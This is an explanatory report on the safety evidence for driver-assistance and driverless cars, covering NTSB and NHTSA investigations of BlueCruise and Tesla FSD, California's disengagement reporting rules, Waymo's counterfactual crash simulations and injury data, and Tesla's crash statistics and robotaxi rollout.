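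The NTSB named the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause of each crash. In San Antonio, it listed the system's inability to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing factor, along with the Honda's position in the lane. In Philadelphia, the contributing factors included the driver's speed and the way Ford had combined BlueCruise with its speed controls.

The NTSB's main recommendations were about design. It asked NHTSA to require driver monitoring that counts repeated short glances, recognises when a driver is looking at a phone instead of the road, and warns soon enough to prevent long periods of looking away. It asked Ford to make the same improvements in new vehicles, to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is running, and to allow less speeding. It also asked the US Department of Transportation to issue guidelines for Level 2 systems, including maximum speeds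 based on what the whole system can handle.

The NTSB also recommended requiring new Level 2 cars to notify the manufacturer automatically of serious crashes and to record what the system and its warnings were doing. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash about two weeks later, when its staff saw the driver's post on an internet forum. Without such requirements, a company with better reporting can appear to have more crashes than a competitor that never hears about many of its own.

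Ford told Reuters that it would take the recommendations "under serious consideration" and pointed out that one of the drivers had been drunk, according to Shepardson. NHTSA said at the time that it had three pending investigations into BlueCruise.

### Two investigations of FSD

Autopilot and BlueCruise mostly failed to react to something that a driver could see. One of NHTSA's investigations of FSD concerns poor camera visibility, which the driver may not know about. FSD relies on cameras, and Tesla's software is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust has degraded their view and warn the driver. NHTSA suspects that it sometimes fails to do either.

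NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD on 17 October 2024, covering about 2.4 million vehicles, after finding four crashes. In March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a step it must take before it can seek a recall (Chakraborty, 2026). The document opening that analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and lists nine crashes, one of them fatal (NHTSA, 2026). Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reported that the agency also thought Tesla might be under-reporting such crashes.

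The engineering analysis, which is not a finding that the cars are defective, was still under way on 2 July 2026. That day NHTSA sent Tesla a further request, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), in which it asked about FSD's potential failure to alert drivers "with sufficient time to respond".

This failure is hard to catch even for an attentive driver. A driver wearing sunglasses may see the road well while low sun dazzles a camera, and so have no sign of a problem until the car fails to slow. Thick fog makes the cameras more likely to miss a stationary vehicle, but the driver may miss it too and be unable to step in.

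NHTSA opened the other investigation in October 2025, citing 58 incidents in which cars using FSD reportedly broke traffic laws, for instance by driving through red lights or entering oncoming lanes. It began as a preliminary evaluation, so the agency still had to examine the allegations. Some owners complained that the car had given no warning of what it was about to do.

Sudden errors of this kind give the driver less time than most of the Autopilot crashes did. Suppose a car waiting at a red light starts to move, accelerating at 2 metres per second squared. If the driver brakes after one second, the car has already moved one metre. If the driver takes 2.72 seconds, the simulator average, it has moved more than seven metres and may be in the path of crossing traffic. NHTSA therefore needs to examine what warning the driver had and how much time there was to react, as well as whether the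 driver was looking.

Disclosures in autumn 2026 made fatal crashes involving FSD public, but redactions limit what outsiders can learn from them. To judge FSD's part in such a crash, they would need to know what the car detected, whether it warned the driver, when the hazard became visible and which controls the driver used. Knowing only that FSD was "engaged" isn't enough. A crash can be reportable under NHTSA's order if a Level 2 system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, even if another vehicle hit the car from behind. In the Autopilot review, NHTSA attributed 165 of the 956 crashes to another vehicle.

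The system may also switch off just before impact, as in the Anhui crash. In crashes at emergency scenes that NHTSA analysed in 2022, Autopilot disengaged on average less than one second before impact, according to Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. agency upgrades Tesla Autopilot safety probe, step before possible recall*. Few drivers could have done anything useful in that time.

### Who is at fault

Tesla says the driver is responsible. It tells owners to keep their eyes on the road and be ready to take over, and repeats these instructions through warnings in the car. The argument is serious because a Level 2 driver is still driving, both in law and under SAE International's definitions, and many of the people in NHTSA's files had ample time to brake. The car's good steering seems a poor excuse for watching a phone.

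The regulators mostly accept that these drivers failed, but they disagree with Tesla about what follows from that. NHTSA can find a safety defect even when an owner has misused a vehicle, if the misuse was reasonably foreseeable. American courts have recognised this principle since the 1970s. When many drivers fail in the same way, telling each of them to be more careful is unlikely to solve the problem, but a manufacturer can change the warnings or the conditions of use in every car.

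There is good evidence that inattention is foreseeable. The NTSB's BlueCruise report cites an IIHS survey of owners of Level 2 cars from three manufacturers. The share who were comfortable treating the system as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52% by manufacturer. Owners choose brands for many reasons, so design may not explain the whole difference. Still, the survey suggests that a warning in the manual has limited effect on what people come to believe by using the car.

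How much a manufacturer must do is harder to settle. Warnings that come too often may annoy drivers into ignoring them, and some people will deliberately get around any monitoring system. A company can reasonably argue that it shouldn't be held responsible for everyone who does. But the San Antonio driver didn't have to defeat Ford's camera, and the drivers in the frontal crashes NHTSA reviewed had met Tesla's requirements, so in those cases the safeguards allowed behaviour they were supposed to prevent.

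The NTSB prefers systems that keep drivers involved, for example by letting them share the steering. It cites research suggesting that slightly less precise lane-keeping can help, because drivers notice the imperfections and stay engaged. Carmakers may be reluctant to sell a system that feels less capable than a rival's, and the United States has no performance standard for driver monitoring that would require them all to accept the same compromise.

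Courts have divided the blame in different ways. In the Tempe case, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The NTSB's findings about Uber's management did not determine whether the company was legally liable, because the agency's job is to prevent crashes and US law bars its reports as evidence in civil claims for damages.

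In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third at fault for a fatal 2019 crash in which a driver using Autopilot had bent down to look for a dropped phone. The jury assigned the other two-thirds to the driver and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. Tesla had argued that the driver alone was to blame, partly because he was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. The company said it would appeal. The verdict applied to one crash and one older version of Autopilot, but the jury rejected the idea that a driver's obvious negligence automatically clears the manufacturer.

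## Counting and simulating takeovers: California's reports and Waymo's evidence

Crash files record the errors that supervisors missed, but when a supervisor catches an error, the only record is often an entry in the car's log. Regulators and companies have tried to use these entries as evidence of safety, either by counting takeovers or by simulating what would have happened without them.

### California's disengagement reports

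In 2014, California began requiring companies that test automated vehicles on its public roads to report their disengagements every year. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a disengagement counted if the technology detected a failure or if safety required the test driver to take control immediately. This definition is narrower than the usual engineering one, which includes every switch from engaged to off.

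For each disengagement, the company had to describe the type of road, the circumstances and whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger started it. It also had to report how many miles each car drove in automated mode each month. Dividing the miles by the disengagements gives one number per company, which makes it easy to rank the companies.

Automotive Fleet reported that Google's test cars averaged 785 miles between disengagements needing immediate manual control in the last quarter of 2014, and 5,318 miles a year later. Google's trained drivers took 0.84 seconds on average to respond. But the campaign group Consumer Watchdog cited the 2017 reports as proof that the cars still needed a human driver, according to Automotive Testing Technology International.

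In *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced that test vehicles had covered more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, and said that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies". The reports leave out tests in other states, simulations, and any system below Level 3, so customers' drives with Tesla's FSD never appear. They also leave out cars operating under a deployment permit, which a company needs for commercial service, so a company's best software can disappear from the count when it goes into service.

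### Why identical software can produce different counts

Suppose two companies use identical software that needs a takeover once every 10,000 miles on motorways and once every 500 miles in a city centre. These numbers are invented. Company A does 90% of its testing on motorways, and company B does 90% in the city. Over 10,000 miles, A can expect

$$\frac{9{,}000}{10{,}000}+\frac{1{,}000}{500}=2.9\ \text{takeovers}$$

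and B can expect 18.1. A seems six times better, although B may be learning more from its harder routes.

The number of disengagements also depends on the person behind the wheel. Suppose a car approaches a stationary lorry and would start braking 40 metres away. A cautious operator takes over at 60 metres, while a more trusting one lets the car brake. Only the cautious operator produces a disengagement, and the company must then decide whether safety required it. One company might report it, while another might classify it as an unnecessary precaution.

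A company could also lower its published figure by telling its operators to wait longer before stepping in, which would make the testing more dangerous.

### What the 2026 rules count instead

On 28 April 2026, California adopted new rules that replace the disengagement reports. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must report system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking, collisions and miles travelled. Some of the rules took effect immediately, and the DMV is phasing in others.

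When it explained the change, the California DMV accepted the argument that the old reports encouraged companies to list routine deactivations irrelevant to safety. It still wants to know when a test driver takes over because of a relevant system failure. Its February proposal defined hard braking as deceleration of more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, with speed falling by at least 3 metres per second, on a road with a limit of 35 miles per hour or more. A computer can measure this the same way in every car, which isn't true of an operator's sense of danger.

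For the new measures, California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines the relevant system failure as a "malfunction" that prevents the system from driving reliably. As under ISO 26262, a company might argue that a trained network's misjudgement is not a malfunction. It could then leave the operator's takeover unreported unless the event also met one of the other definitions. Whether this happens will depend on how strictly the DMV interprets "malfunction".

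The rules also require a company to complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver before it tests a light vehicle without one, and another 50,000 without a driver before it applies for commercial deployment. The company must also submit a safety case. The DMV can examine how the car drove over those miles, but they are far too few to establish how often it would crash.

### Trackers run by Tesla owners

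Because FSD is outside California's reporting rules, some Tesla owners publish their own figures. Volunteers record their miles and disengagements on websites such as the FSD Community Tracker. They generally mark a disengagement as critical if they think it prevented a crash or another unsafe act, such as running a red light. The tracker calculates miles per critical disengagement for each software version.

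Drives recorded by owners are a weaker version of California's measure. A testing company had to report all its qualifying disengagements, whereas an owner can record a frightening drive and forget the dull ones, or do the reverse. Volunteers are usually enthusiasts who know the system well, so they may take over before an ordinary customer would notice anything wrong. Drivers may also disagree about whether a late lane change was critical or just annoying, and nobody replays the event to check.

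Small numbers make comparisons between versions even less reliable. If volunteers record two critical disengagements in the first 3,000 miles of a new release, the average is one every 1,500 miles. But even with perfect reporting, random variation leaves a 95% confidence interval from about one every 415 miles to one every 12,400. An apparent tenfold improvement over the previous release might be due to chance in which drives people logged. The trackers are useful for collecting examples of what goes wrong, and a sudden change in them may be worth investigating, but they can't show how often FSD would crash without its driver.

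### Replaying a scene without the takeover

A better way to judge a takeover is to ask whether anything would have hit the car without it. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) did this for Waymo's cars around Phoenix, Arizona, using a five-step method of counterfactual simulation.

1. Engineers take the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, together with its sensor recordings.
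2. They run the driving software from that moment and calculate where the car would have gone over the next few seconds.
3. They compare this path with the recorded movements of everyone else. If the paths never overlap, they count no collision.
4. If the paths do overlap, they replace the other road user's recorded movement with a model of how a person would have tried to avoid the collision.
5. If there is still contact, they estimate how severe it would have been from the speeds, the angle and what was hit.

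The fourth step matters because other people react to what the car does. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a car that slows for a pedestrian on the pavement. Its operator sees that the pedestrian doesn't want to cross, takes over and speeds back up, so the driver behind never needs to brake. In the simulation the car keeps slowing, and the recorded car behind would drive through it. A real driver would probably have braked, so the simulation has to model that response.

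The study covered 6.1 million miles with trained operators in 2019 and 65,000 miles with nobody behind the wheel from January 2019 to September 2020. Schwall and colleagues counted every contact, even a pedestrian walking into the side of a stopped car. They found 47 contacts, 18 actual and 29 simulated. Two of the simulated events had also been real collisions, but they were worse in the simulation, where the operator did not take over.

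| Estimated severity | Actual contacts | Simulated contacts |
|---|---|---|
| No injury expected | 14 | 16 |
| Injury possible, no airbag deployed | 1 | 8 |
| Injury possible, airbag deployed in at least one vehicle | 3 | 5 |
| More severe | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

Without the simulations, the record would show 20 contacts instead of 47. It would also look less serious, because the operators had prevented or softened most of the contacts that could have injured someone.

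The study also shows that a raw count of takeovers is a poor measure of danger. Schwall and colleagues report that more than 99.9% of disengagements led to no simulated contact. If that share applies to the 2019 miles, the 27 disengagements that produced a new contact in simulation were among at least 27,000 in total, or more than one every 230 miles. Counting every disengagement as a dangerous error would exaggerate the danger about a thousandfold.

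Nearly all 47 events involved a mistake or traffic violation by someone else. This supports Waymo's claim that its car rarely caused trouble, but it doesn't mean the software did everything possible. In four of the events, the Waymo car slowed to turn right and another car tried to pass it on the right. The other driver may have been at fault in all four, but the operators took over and avoided contact, whereas in simulation the software made the turn and the cars collided.

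### Testing the simulation

The number of simulated crashes depends on how quickly the modelled people react. Suppose two cars travel at 15 metres per second, 15 metres apart, and the front one brakes to a stop at 4 metres per second squared. The rear car can brake at 6 metres per second squared. If its driver responds after 1.5 seconds, it stops almost 2 metres behind the front car. If the driver takes 2 seconds, the simulation records a crash, with the rear car hitting the front one at a speed difference of 6 metres per second, about 13 miles per hour.

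Waymo's published results used models that gave one response to each situation. With a response time of 1.5 seconds, 100 repetitions of this scene would produce no contact. If 30% of real drivers need at least 2 seconds, about 30 of the 100 would end in a crash. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that assigning probabilities would be better but more complex. Their method can also overstate crashes. In one event, a car came towards the Waymo on the wrong side of the road at night. In the simulation, the Waymo stopped and the other car struck it at 29 miles per hour, because Waymo modelled the other driver as impaired or exhausted and did not have the car swerve. A more alert driver might have avoided the Waymo.

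Schwall and colleagues ran each simulation with the software version that had been in the car at the time of the takeover, so the results describe Waymo's system in 2019. Their newest version might have performed misleadingly well, because it had benefited from those events. Old takeovers also can't reveal every new fault. If a retrained network handles all the old scenes but now brakes for shadows, the scenes in which its predecessor needed help may contain no example of the new mistake.

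The recordings become less suitable as the simulated car moves away from the real car's path, because its cameras would have seen something different. This is one reason to simulate only a few seconds. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes closed-course tests to check, for example, that simulated hard braking matches the real car's. In that document, Waymo rejects the idea that either simulation or real driving alone is enough to decide that a car is ready.

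Waymo has since used a simulated human driver to defend the behaviour of its driverless cars. In January 2026, one of them hit a child who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports Waymo's account that the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before contact. Waymo said that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour.

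That comparison is relevant to how fast the car reacted once the child appeared. But other children and a crossing guard were nearby, and a double-parked vehicle hid the child, so a careful driver might have approached more slowly. A model that puts the human in "this same situation" leaves out the choice of approach speed, whereas NHTSA said it would examine the car's intended behaviour around schools, including its speed.

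### How many miles without a death?

Schwall and colleagues found no actual or simulated event above the lower severity classes, but 6.1 million miles was too short a distance to say much about how often severe ones happen. To see why, suppose that deaths occur independently at a constant rate of *λ* per mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without one is

$$P(0)=e^{-\lambda n}$$

The 95% upper limit is the rate at which such a lucky record would happen only 5% of the time. Setting the chance to 0.05 gives

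$$\lambda=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Under the statistical rule of three, a record of no severe events in 6.1 million miles means the true rate could plausibly be as high as one in every 2 million miles, or about 49 per 100 million. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The record therefore didn't rule out that the car was far more dangerous than a human driver, although it didn't show that the car was dangerous.

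Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, worked out the mileage needed in *Driving to Safety* (2016). To show with 95% confidence that a car's fatality rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles, a fleet without any deaths needs

$$n=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{1.09/100{,}000{,}000}\approx 275\ \text{million miles}$$

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover the required distance. A single death would raise that distance to about 435 million miles. Injuries are easier to study because they are more common. At the 2013 rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, fewer than 4 million miles without an injury would be enough.

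Showing that a car is safer than a human driver takes more miles than showing that it is no worse. RAND estimated that it would take 5 billion miles to show a 20% improvement in the fatality rate. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 55 deaths and the safer cars about 44, a difference only slightly larger than chance could produce. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few, and proposes limits designed for zero to ten fatal crashes. The objection matters less at 44 deaths than at two or three, and it doesn't affect the 275 million miles, because the rule of three doesn't use the normal distribution.

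No number of supervised miles can fill this quota, because they only put an upper limit on the crash rate of the software and supervisor together. If supervisors catch 99% of the errors that would have been fatal, 275 million supervised miles without a death are compatible with software that would cause up to 109 deaths per 100 million miles on its own. Counterfactual simulation can estimate how many deaths the supervisors prevented, but the result then depends on the simulation's models as well as the miles driven.

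### How Waymo removed the driver

Before Waymo was a separate company, Google considered selling a driver-assistance system for motorways. In 2012 it let some employees use a prototype on their commutes. They had promised to watch the road and knew that cameras were filming them, but Google later said that they soon stopped paying attention, and that one searched the back seat for a laptop charger while the car was travelling at 65 miles per hour. Google abandoned the product and concentrated on cars that would need no help from the person inside.

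Waymo still used safety drivers for testing. Schwall and colleagues write that it chose operators with good driving records, set strict rules on phone use and continually monitored them for drowsiness. Waymo made its first public-road trip without a driver in Austin, Texas, in 2015. In early 2020, only 5–10% of its 1,000 to 2,000 weekly rides in the Phoenix area had nobody at the wheel. It opened the driverless service to the public there that October.

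Driverless miles show how the system performs without a supervisor. Waymo (2023) reported two collisions serious enough for a police report in its first million miles without a driver. The American average is about 3.3 vehicles in police-reported crashes per million miles. An exactly average fleet would have had two or fewer in a million miles about 36% of the time, so the early record was encouraging but, with so few collisions, only weak evidence that Waymo's cars were safer than average.

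### Waymo's crash record without a driver

The latest peer-reviewed comparison by Waymo's researchers, Kusano and colleagues (2025), covers 56.7 million driverless miles. According to Waymo, its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. The comparison counts crashes regardless of fault.

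Waymo has applied the same methods on its website to a larger total of 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. It matches the figures for human drivers to the places where its cars drive most. The table shows some of the results for crashes in which anyone reported an injury.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
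| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |

Overall, Waymo calculates that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death. The second figure is based on about 3 crashes, compared with 58 expected for human drivers. With so few crashes, the true number expected over that distance could be close to 9, but even that would be 85% below the human benchmark. Rear-end crashes have fallen much less, since a car can do only so much to avoid being hit from behind, and they now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

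The injury comparison includes a correction for the estimated 32% of human injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without it, the reduction would still be about 74%. Insurance claims provide a partial check. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million miles by the reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo. The study found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for the general driving population and 90% fewer than for drivers of the newest cars.

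This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than the average driver on the same kinds of streets. That average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a sober, attentive person in a modern car would be a harder benchmark. The comparison excludes motorways and doesn't adjust for the time of day. Waymo's 271.3 million miles can't be compared directly with RAND's 275 million, because Waymo's figures combine deaths with serious injuries and RAND's calculation requires zero deaths.

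### Help from a distance

Waymo's cars can still get help from people. California's 2026 rules distinguish a remote driver, who steers or brakes in real time, from a remote assistant, who gives the car information, advice or a new goal. An assistant must be able to stop the car, but isn't responsible for correcting errors at the last moment. The car usually has to detect that it needs help and send a request, and in a sudden emergency there may be no time for a reply.

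A human assistant can also give the wrong answer. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. According to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a query to remote assistance about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human-driven vehicles also passed it, and nobody was hurt.

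In Austin, the software stopped correctly, and the violation came after a remote human agent advised the car. The agent had to rely on what the car sent, whereas a supervisor in the driver's seat would have seen the bus directly. Engineers must therefore include the error rate of human assistance when they assess a driverless service. That rate may be small, but crash counts omit errors like this one, in which no child was in the way.

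### The school-bus recall

Waymo's recall of December 2025 had a different cause. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that its cars were designed to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. This feature began to conflict with stopping for school buses after a software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. The system sometimes treated a car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on.

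The first known case was on 22 September, and Waymo found it through its own monitoring. Cameras on Austin's school buses recorded many of the others. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October, and the update that followed covered 3,067 cars. A safety driver could have braked when the car began to move, and the takeover would have been logged. Passengers in the back had no brake pedal and might not have noticed the mistake, and some of the cars were empty.

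CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported at least four more violations in Austin between the update and late January 2026. When NHTSA opened its inquiry into the remedy in November 2026, Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

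Waymo also argues that its cars behave better around school buses than people do, and points out that Austin used to record more than 10,000 violations by human drivers a year. But Austin has far more human drivers than Waymos, so the totals don't show which group behaves better. A fair comparison would need the number of times each group met a stopped school bus. Waymo has said only that its cars handle thousands of such encounters a week across the country.

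California also acted on dangerous freeway behaviour despite Waymo's good crash record. On 11 November 2026, the DMV barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways after three of them entered an active construction zone and another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, but CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reported that they came after similar incidents in May and measures intended to correct the problem. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all its markets. Kelety's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reported on 17 November that the company was continuing its freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel.

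## Tesla's staged release: from selected owners to cars without a steering wheel

Waymo could keep testing on freeways with staff behind the wheel, but Tesla's newest robotaxi, the Cybercab, has no steering wheel or pedals. Over the six years before its launch, Tesla gave FSD to more and more owners and then removed the supervisor from some of the cars.

| Date | Stage | Who could take over |
|---|---|---|
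| October 2020 | Test version ("beta") for selected owners | The owner, from the driver's seat |
| Autumn 2021 | Owners with a high enough driving score | The owner, from the driver's seat |
| September 2022 | About 160,000 testers | The owner, from the driver's seat |
| November 2022 | Every North American buyer who wanted it | The owner, from the driver's seat |
| Spring 2024 | "Beta" becomes "Supervised" | The owner, from the driver's seat |
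| June 2025 | Robotaxis in Austin, Texas | A Tesla monitor in the front seat, or a remote operator |
| January 2026 | Rides without a monitor | A remote operator |
| 3 September 2026 | Cybercab service in Austin | Nobody inside the car at road speed |

### The evidence behind the early stages

The first testers had no record of customers' drives to rely on, so the small number of cars was the main protection. Tesla chose the next group using a driving score. Tesla's *Previous Safety Score Versions* describes a formula that predicts how many collisions a driver would have per million miles, based on habits such as driving without a seat belt. The formula excludes any driving with cruise control, automatic steering or FSD switched on, and the five seconds afterwards, so it measures how well people drive by hand. Someone who brakes gently and keeps a good distance may still look at a phone once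 the car is steering itself.

The score created another problem when Tesla dropped it in November 2022 and admitted everyone else who had paid, because the beta's record up to then came largely from people Tesla had picked for careful driving. The record was also short, at about 6 million miles in 2021 and 80 million in 2022, according to figures relayed by Teslarati (2026). At the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about one death over that distance, so the beta's miles gave almost no evidence about fatal crashes.

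Tesla published an early crash rate once about 400,000 people were using the beta. InsideEVs' *Check Out Tesla's FSD Beta Crash Stats* reported it as one crash with an airbag deployment every 3.2 million miles, compared with a claimed American average of one every 600,000 miles.

In February 2023, three months after the wide release, Tesla recalled the beta in about 363,000 cars. NHTSA was concerned that the software could drive straight on from a turn-only lane, enter a junction without stopping at a stop sign, or go through a yellow light without due caution. Tesla changed the software remotely. More than two years of testing by owners had not removed these faults before the wide release. *New Tesla FSD safety data* (Koopman, 2025) cites the recall as a reason not to judge safety by crash rates alone, since a car with an acceptable rate can still behave dangerously in specific situations.

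The new name in 2024 described the owner's job more honestly but did not change it.

### What Tesla counts as a crash

Tesla relies heavily on crash statistics to justify going further. According to Reuters' *Tesla’s AI trainers reveal major gaps in its self-driving tech*, the company's chief financial officer first claimed in July 2025, soon after the robotaxi launch, that FSD was ten times safer than human drivers. That November, Musk told shareholders that Tesla would study the safety statistics and, within a month or two, let drivers text while using FSD. Six months later, Tesla had not allowed drivers to do this.

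Tesla's *Article 39*, a set of studies prepared for European regulators, defines a major collision as one that fires an airbag or another single-use restraint. A minor collision fires none of these but changes the car's speed by at least 8 kilometres per hour within 150 milliseconds. Tesla attributes a collision to FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before it.

A car can kill a pedestrian without deploying an airbag, and such a crash would not count as major. Koopman adds that the most violent crashes can destroy the equipment that reports them. He knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it received no data. Tesla's safety report also has no separate figure for deaths.

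The five-second limit sensibly includes crashes in which the driver took over, or the system disengaged, just before impact, but NHTSA's reporting order uses 30 seconds. If FSD drifts into the wrong lane, the owner takes over, and the car crashes six seconds later, Tesla counts that as a manual-driving crash. This improves FSD's rate and worsens the rate it is compared with. The size of this effect is unknown. In Wang and Zhou's recordings of takeovers, about three-quarters of the conflicts were over within five seconds, so the limit probably captures most such crashes but not all.

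### Old cars, new cars and different roads

Tesla's advertised figures compare FSD with the average American car. In November 2025 Tesla claimed that cars using FSD had seven times fewer major collisions. To estimate the American average, it uses a federal sample of crashes in which at least one vehicle was towed away. No airbag deployed in many of those crashes, yet Tesla counts its own major collisions by whether an airbag or similar device deployed. Reuters calculated that this mismatch inflated Tesla's safety claim by a factor of three, and noted that the same federal data identify the crashes in which airbags deployed. The average American car is also more than 12 years old and lacks safety features that every carmaker now sells.

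Eleven traffic-safety researchers examined the method for Reuters in 2026, and ten of them called the result misleading marketing. Tesla did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions. On its website, the company defends the tow-truck sample as the closest match among the federal sources and says that the estimate's limitations could make it too high or too low. It also argues that the fairest comparison is with Teslas driven by hand. Tesla is right about that, and *Article 39* contains enough data to check the comparison.

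The table covers North America from January to October 2025. "Manual" means Teslas driven by hand that have modern safety features, such as automatic emergency braking.

| Road | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | FSD: major collisions per million miles | Manual: major collisions per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 63% | 46% | 0.118 | 0.213 |
| Main through road | 11% | 10% | 0.144 | 0.459 |
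| Busier urban street | 22% | 33% | 0.383 | 0.760 |
| Local street | 4% | 11% | 0.597 | 0.999 |

In total, FSD had 382 major collisions in 1,912 million miles, or one every 5 million. The manually driven cars had 12,668 in 24,990 million, or one every 2 million. FSD therefore seems 2.5 times safer. But owners used it more on motorways, where everyone crashes less. To remove that advantage, you can work out FSD's rate as if its miles had the same mix of roads as the manual miles:

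$$0.457(0.118)+0.100(0.144)+0.330(0.383)+0.113(0.597)\approx 0.262$$

The manual rate is 0.507 per million miles, so the advantage shrinks to a factor of 1.9. Koopman got a similar figure, 1.8, from Tesla's November 2025 report, though he doubted the data could support any conclusion.

His doubt is about what remains after the roads are equal. Tesla acknowledges that it can't adjust for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the manoeuvres. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of manual miles are in bad conditions, where crashes are ten times as common, and that owners never use FSD in them. The average manual rate is then

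$$0.9\times 1+0.1\times 10=1.9$$

times the rate in good conditions. FSD would seem 1.9 times safer even if it made no difference at all. Real owners surely use FSD in some bad weather, so this is an extreme case. Still, a milder version could account for part of the gap. Owners who pay for FSD may also be older or live in places with better roads.

Changes in the mix of roads driven can mislead critics too. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, reports that airbag crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance rose by 186% off the motorway and 160% on it in the first nine months of 2026, to 950 in all. But the number of miles driven also grew quickly. Motorhead also reports that the share of FSD miles off the motorway rose from 36% to 42% between two of Tesla's reports, which would raise the average crash rate even if FSD drove no worse on any road. The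 crash counts justify a closer look, but they don't support the claim in the title.

### How the driver's corrections enter the figure

If FSD steers towards a cyclist and the owner brakes in time, Tesla's count of FSD collisions doesn't change, and the miles driven with the system on still count as FSD miles without a crash. Former Tesla employees who labelled training video told Reuters that they had seen such cases, including drivers who took over at the last second when FSD failed to recognise pedestrians in crossings. Reuters did not see the clips, and people whose job is to review failures can't say how common such cases are.

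In *Article 39*, Tesla lists the driver's ability to take over among the reasons for its low collision rates, and argues that judging FSD only by its manoeuvres would misrepresent the safety design. This is fair for a Level 2 product, because the owner and other road users care how often the car crashes with a driver supervising it.

A robotaxi has no owner to catch its errors, so the collision rate for supervised driving doesn't apply to it. If owners catch 80% of the errors that would otherwise cause a major collision, one collision every 5 million miles with supervision becomes one every million without it. If they catch 99%, it becomes one every 50,000 miles. Both estimates overstate the increase, because they treat every collision as FSD's error when other drivers cause many of them. Tesla's crash data don't include the share of errors that owners catch, so they can't show which estimate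 is closer to the truth.

The trend over time is better evidence about the software. On busier urban streets, FSD's rate of major collisions fell by 43% between 2024 and 2025, while the rate for manual driving barely changed. Tesla says that drivers also disengaged FSD less often, but the study it cites for the disengagement rates is about driver fatigue. If drivers had only become less careful, they would have disengaged less but crashed more. A fall in both suggests that the software was making fewer dangerous errors, unless owners had started using it on easier trips.

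### Monitors and remote operators

The robotaxi service began in June 2025 with about a dozen Model Ys in Austin, each with an employee in the front seat, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis Failing To Adhere To Basic Austin Traffic* (2025). These monitors sat on the passenger side, away from the pedals. Other staff worked remotely.

Four former employees told Reuters that before such public displays, staff worked long hours mapping routes and training the software on particular hazards. They said Tesla could not repeat this work on a large scale. If they are right, a good record in Austin partly reflects that preparation and is weaker evidence of how the cars would perform in another city. Musk has long said that Tesla's system doesn't need such local mapping.

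Tesla began running cars without monitors in January 2026. It published its first safety report on the robotaxis on 21 October, seven weeks after the Cybercab went into service. Outsiders who wanted to judge either step beforehand had to rely on crash filings and on statistics from supervised cars.

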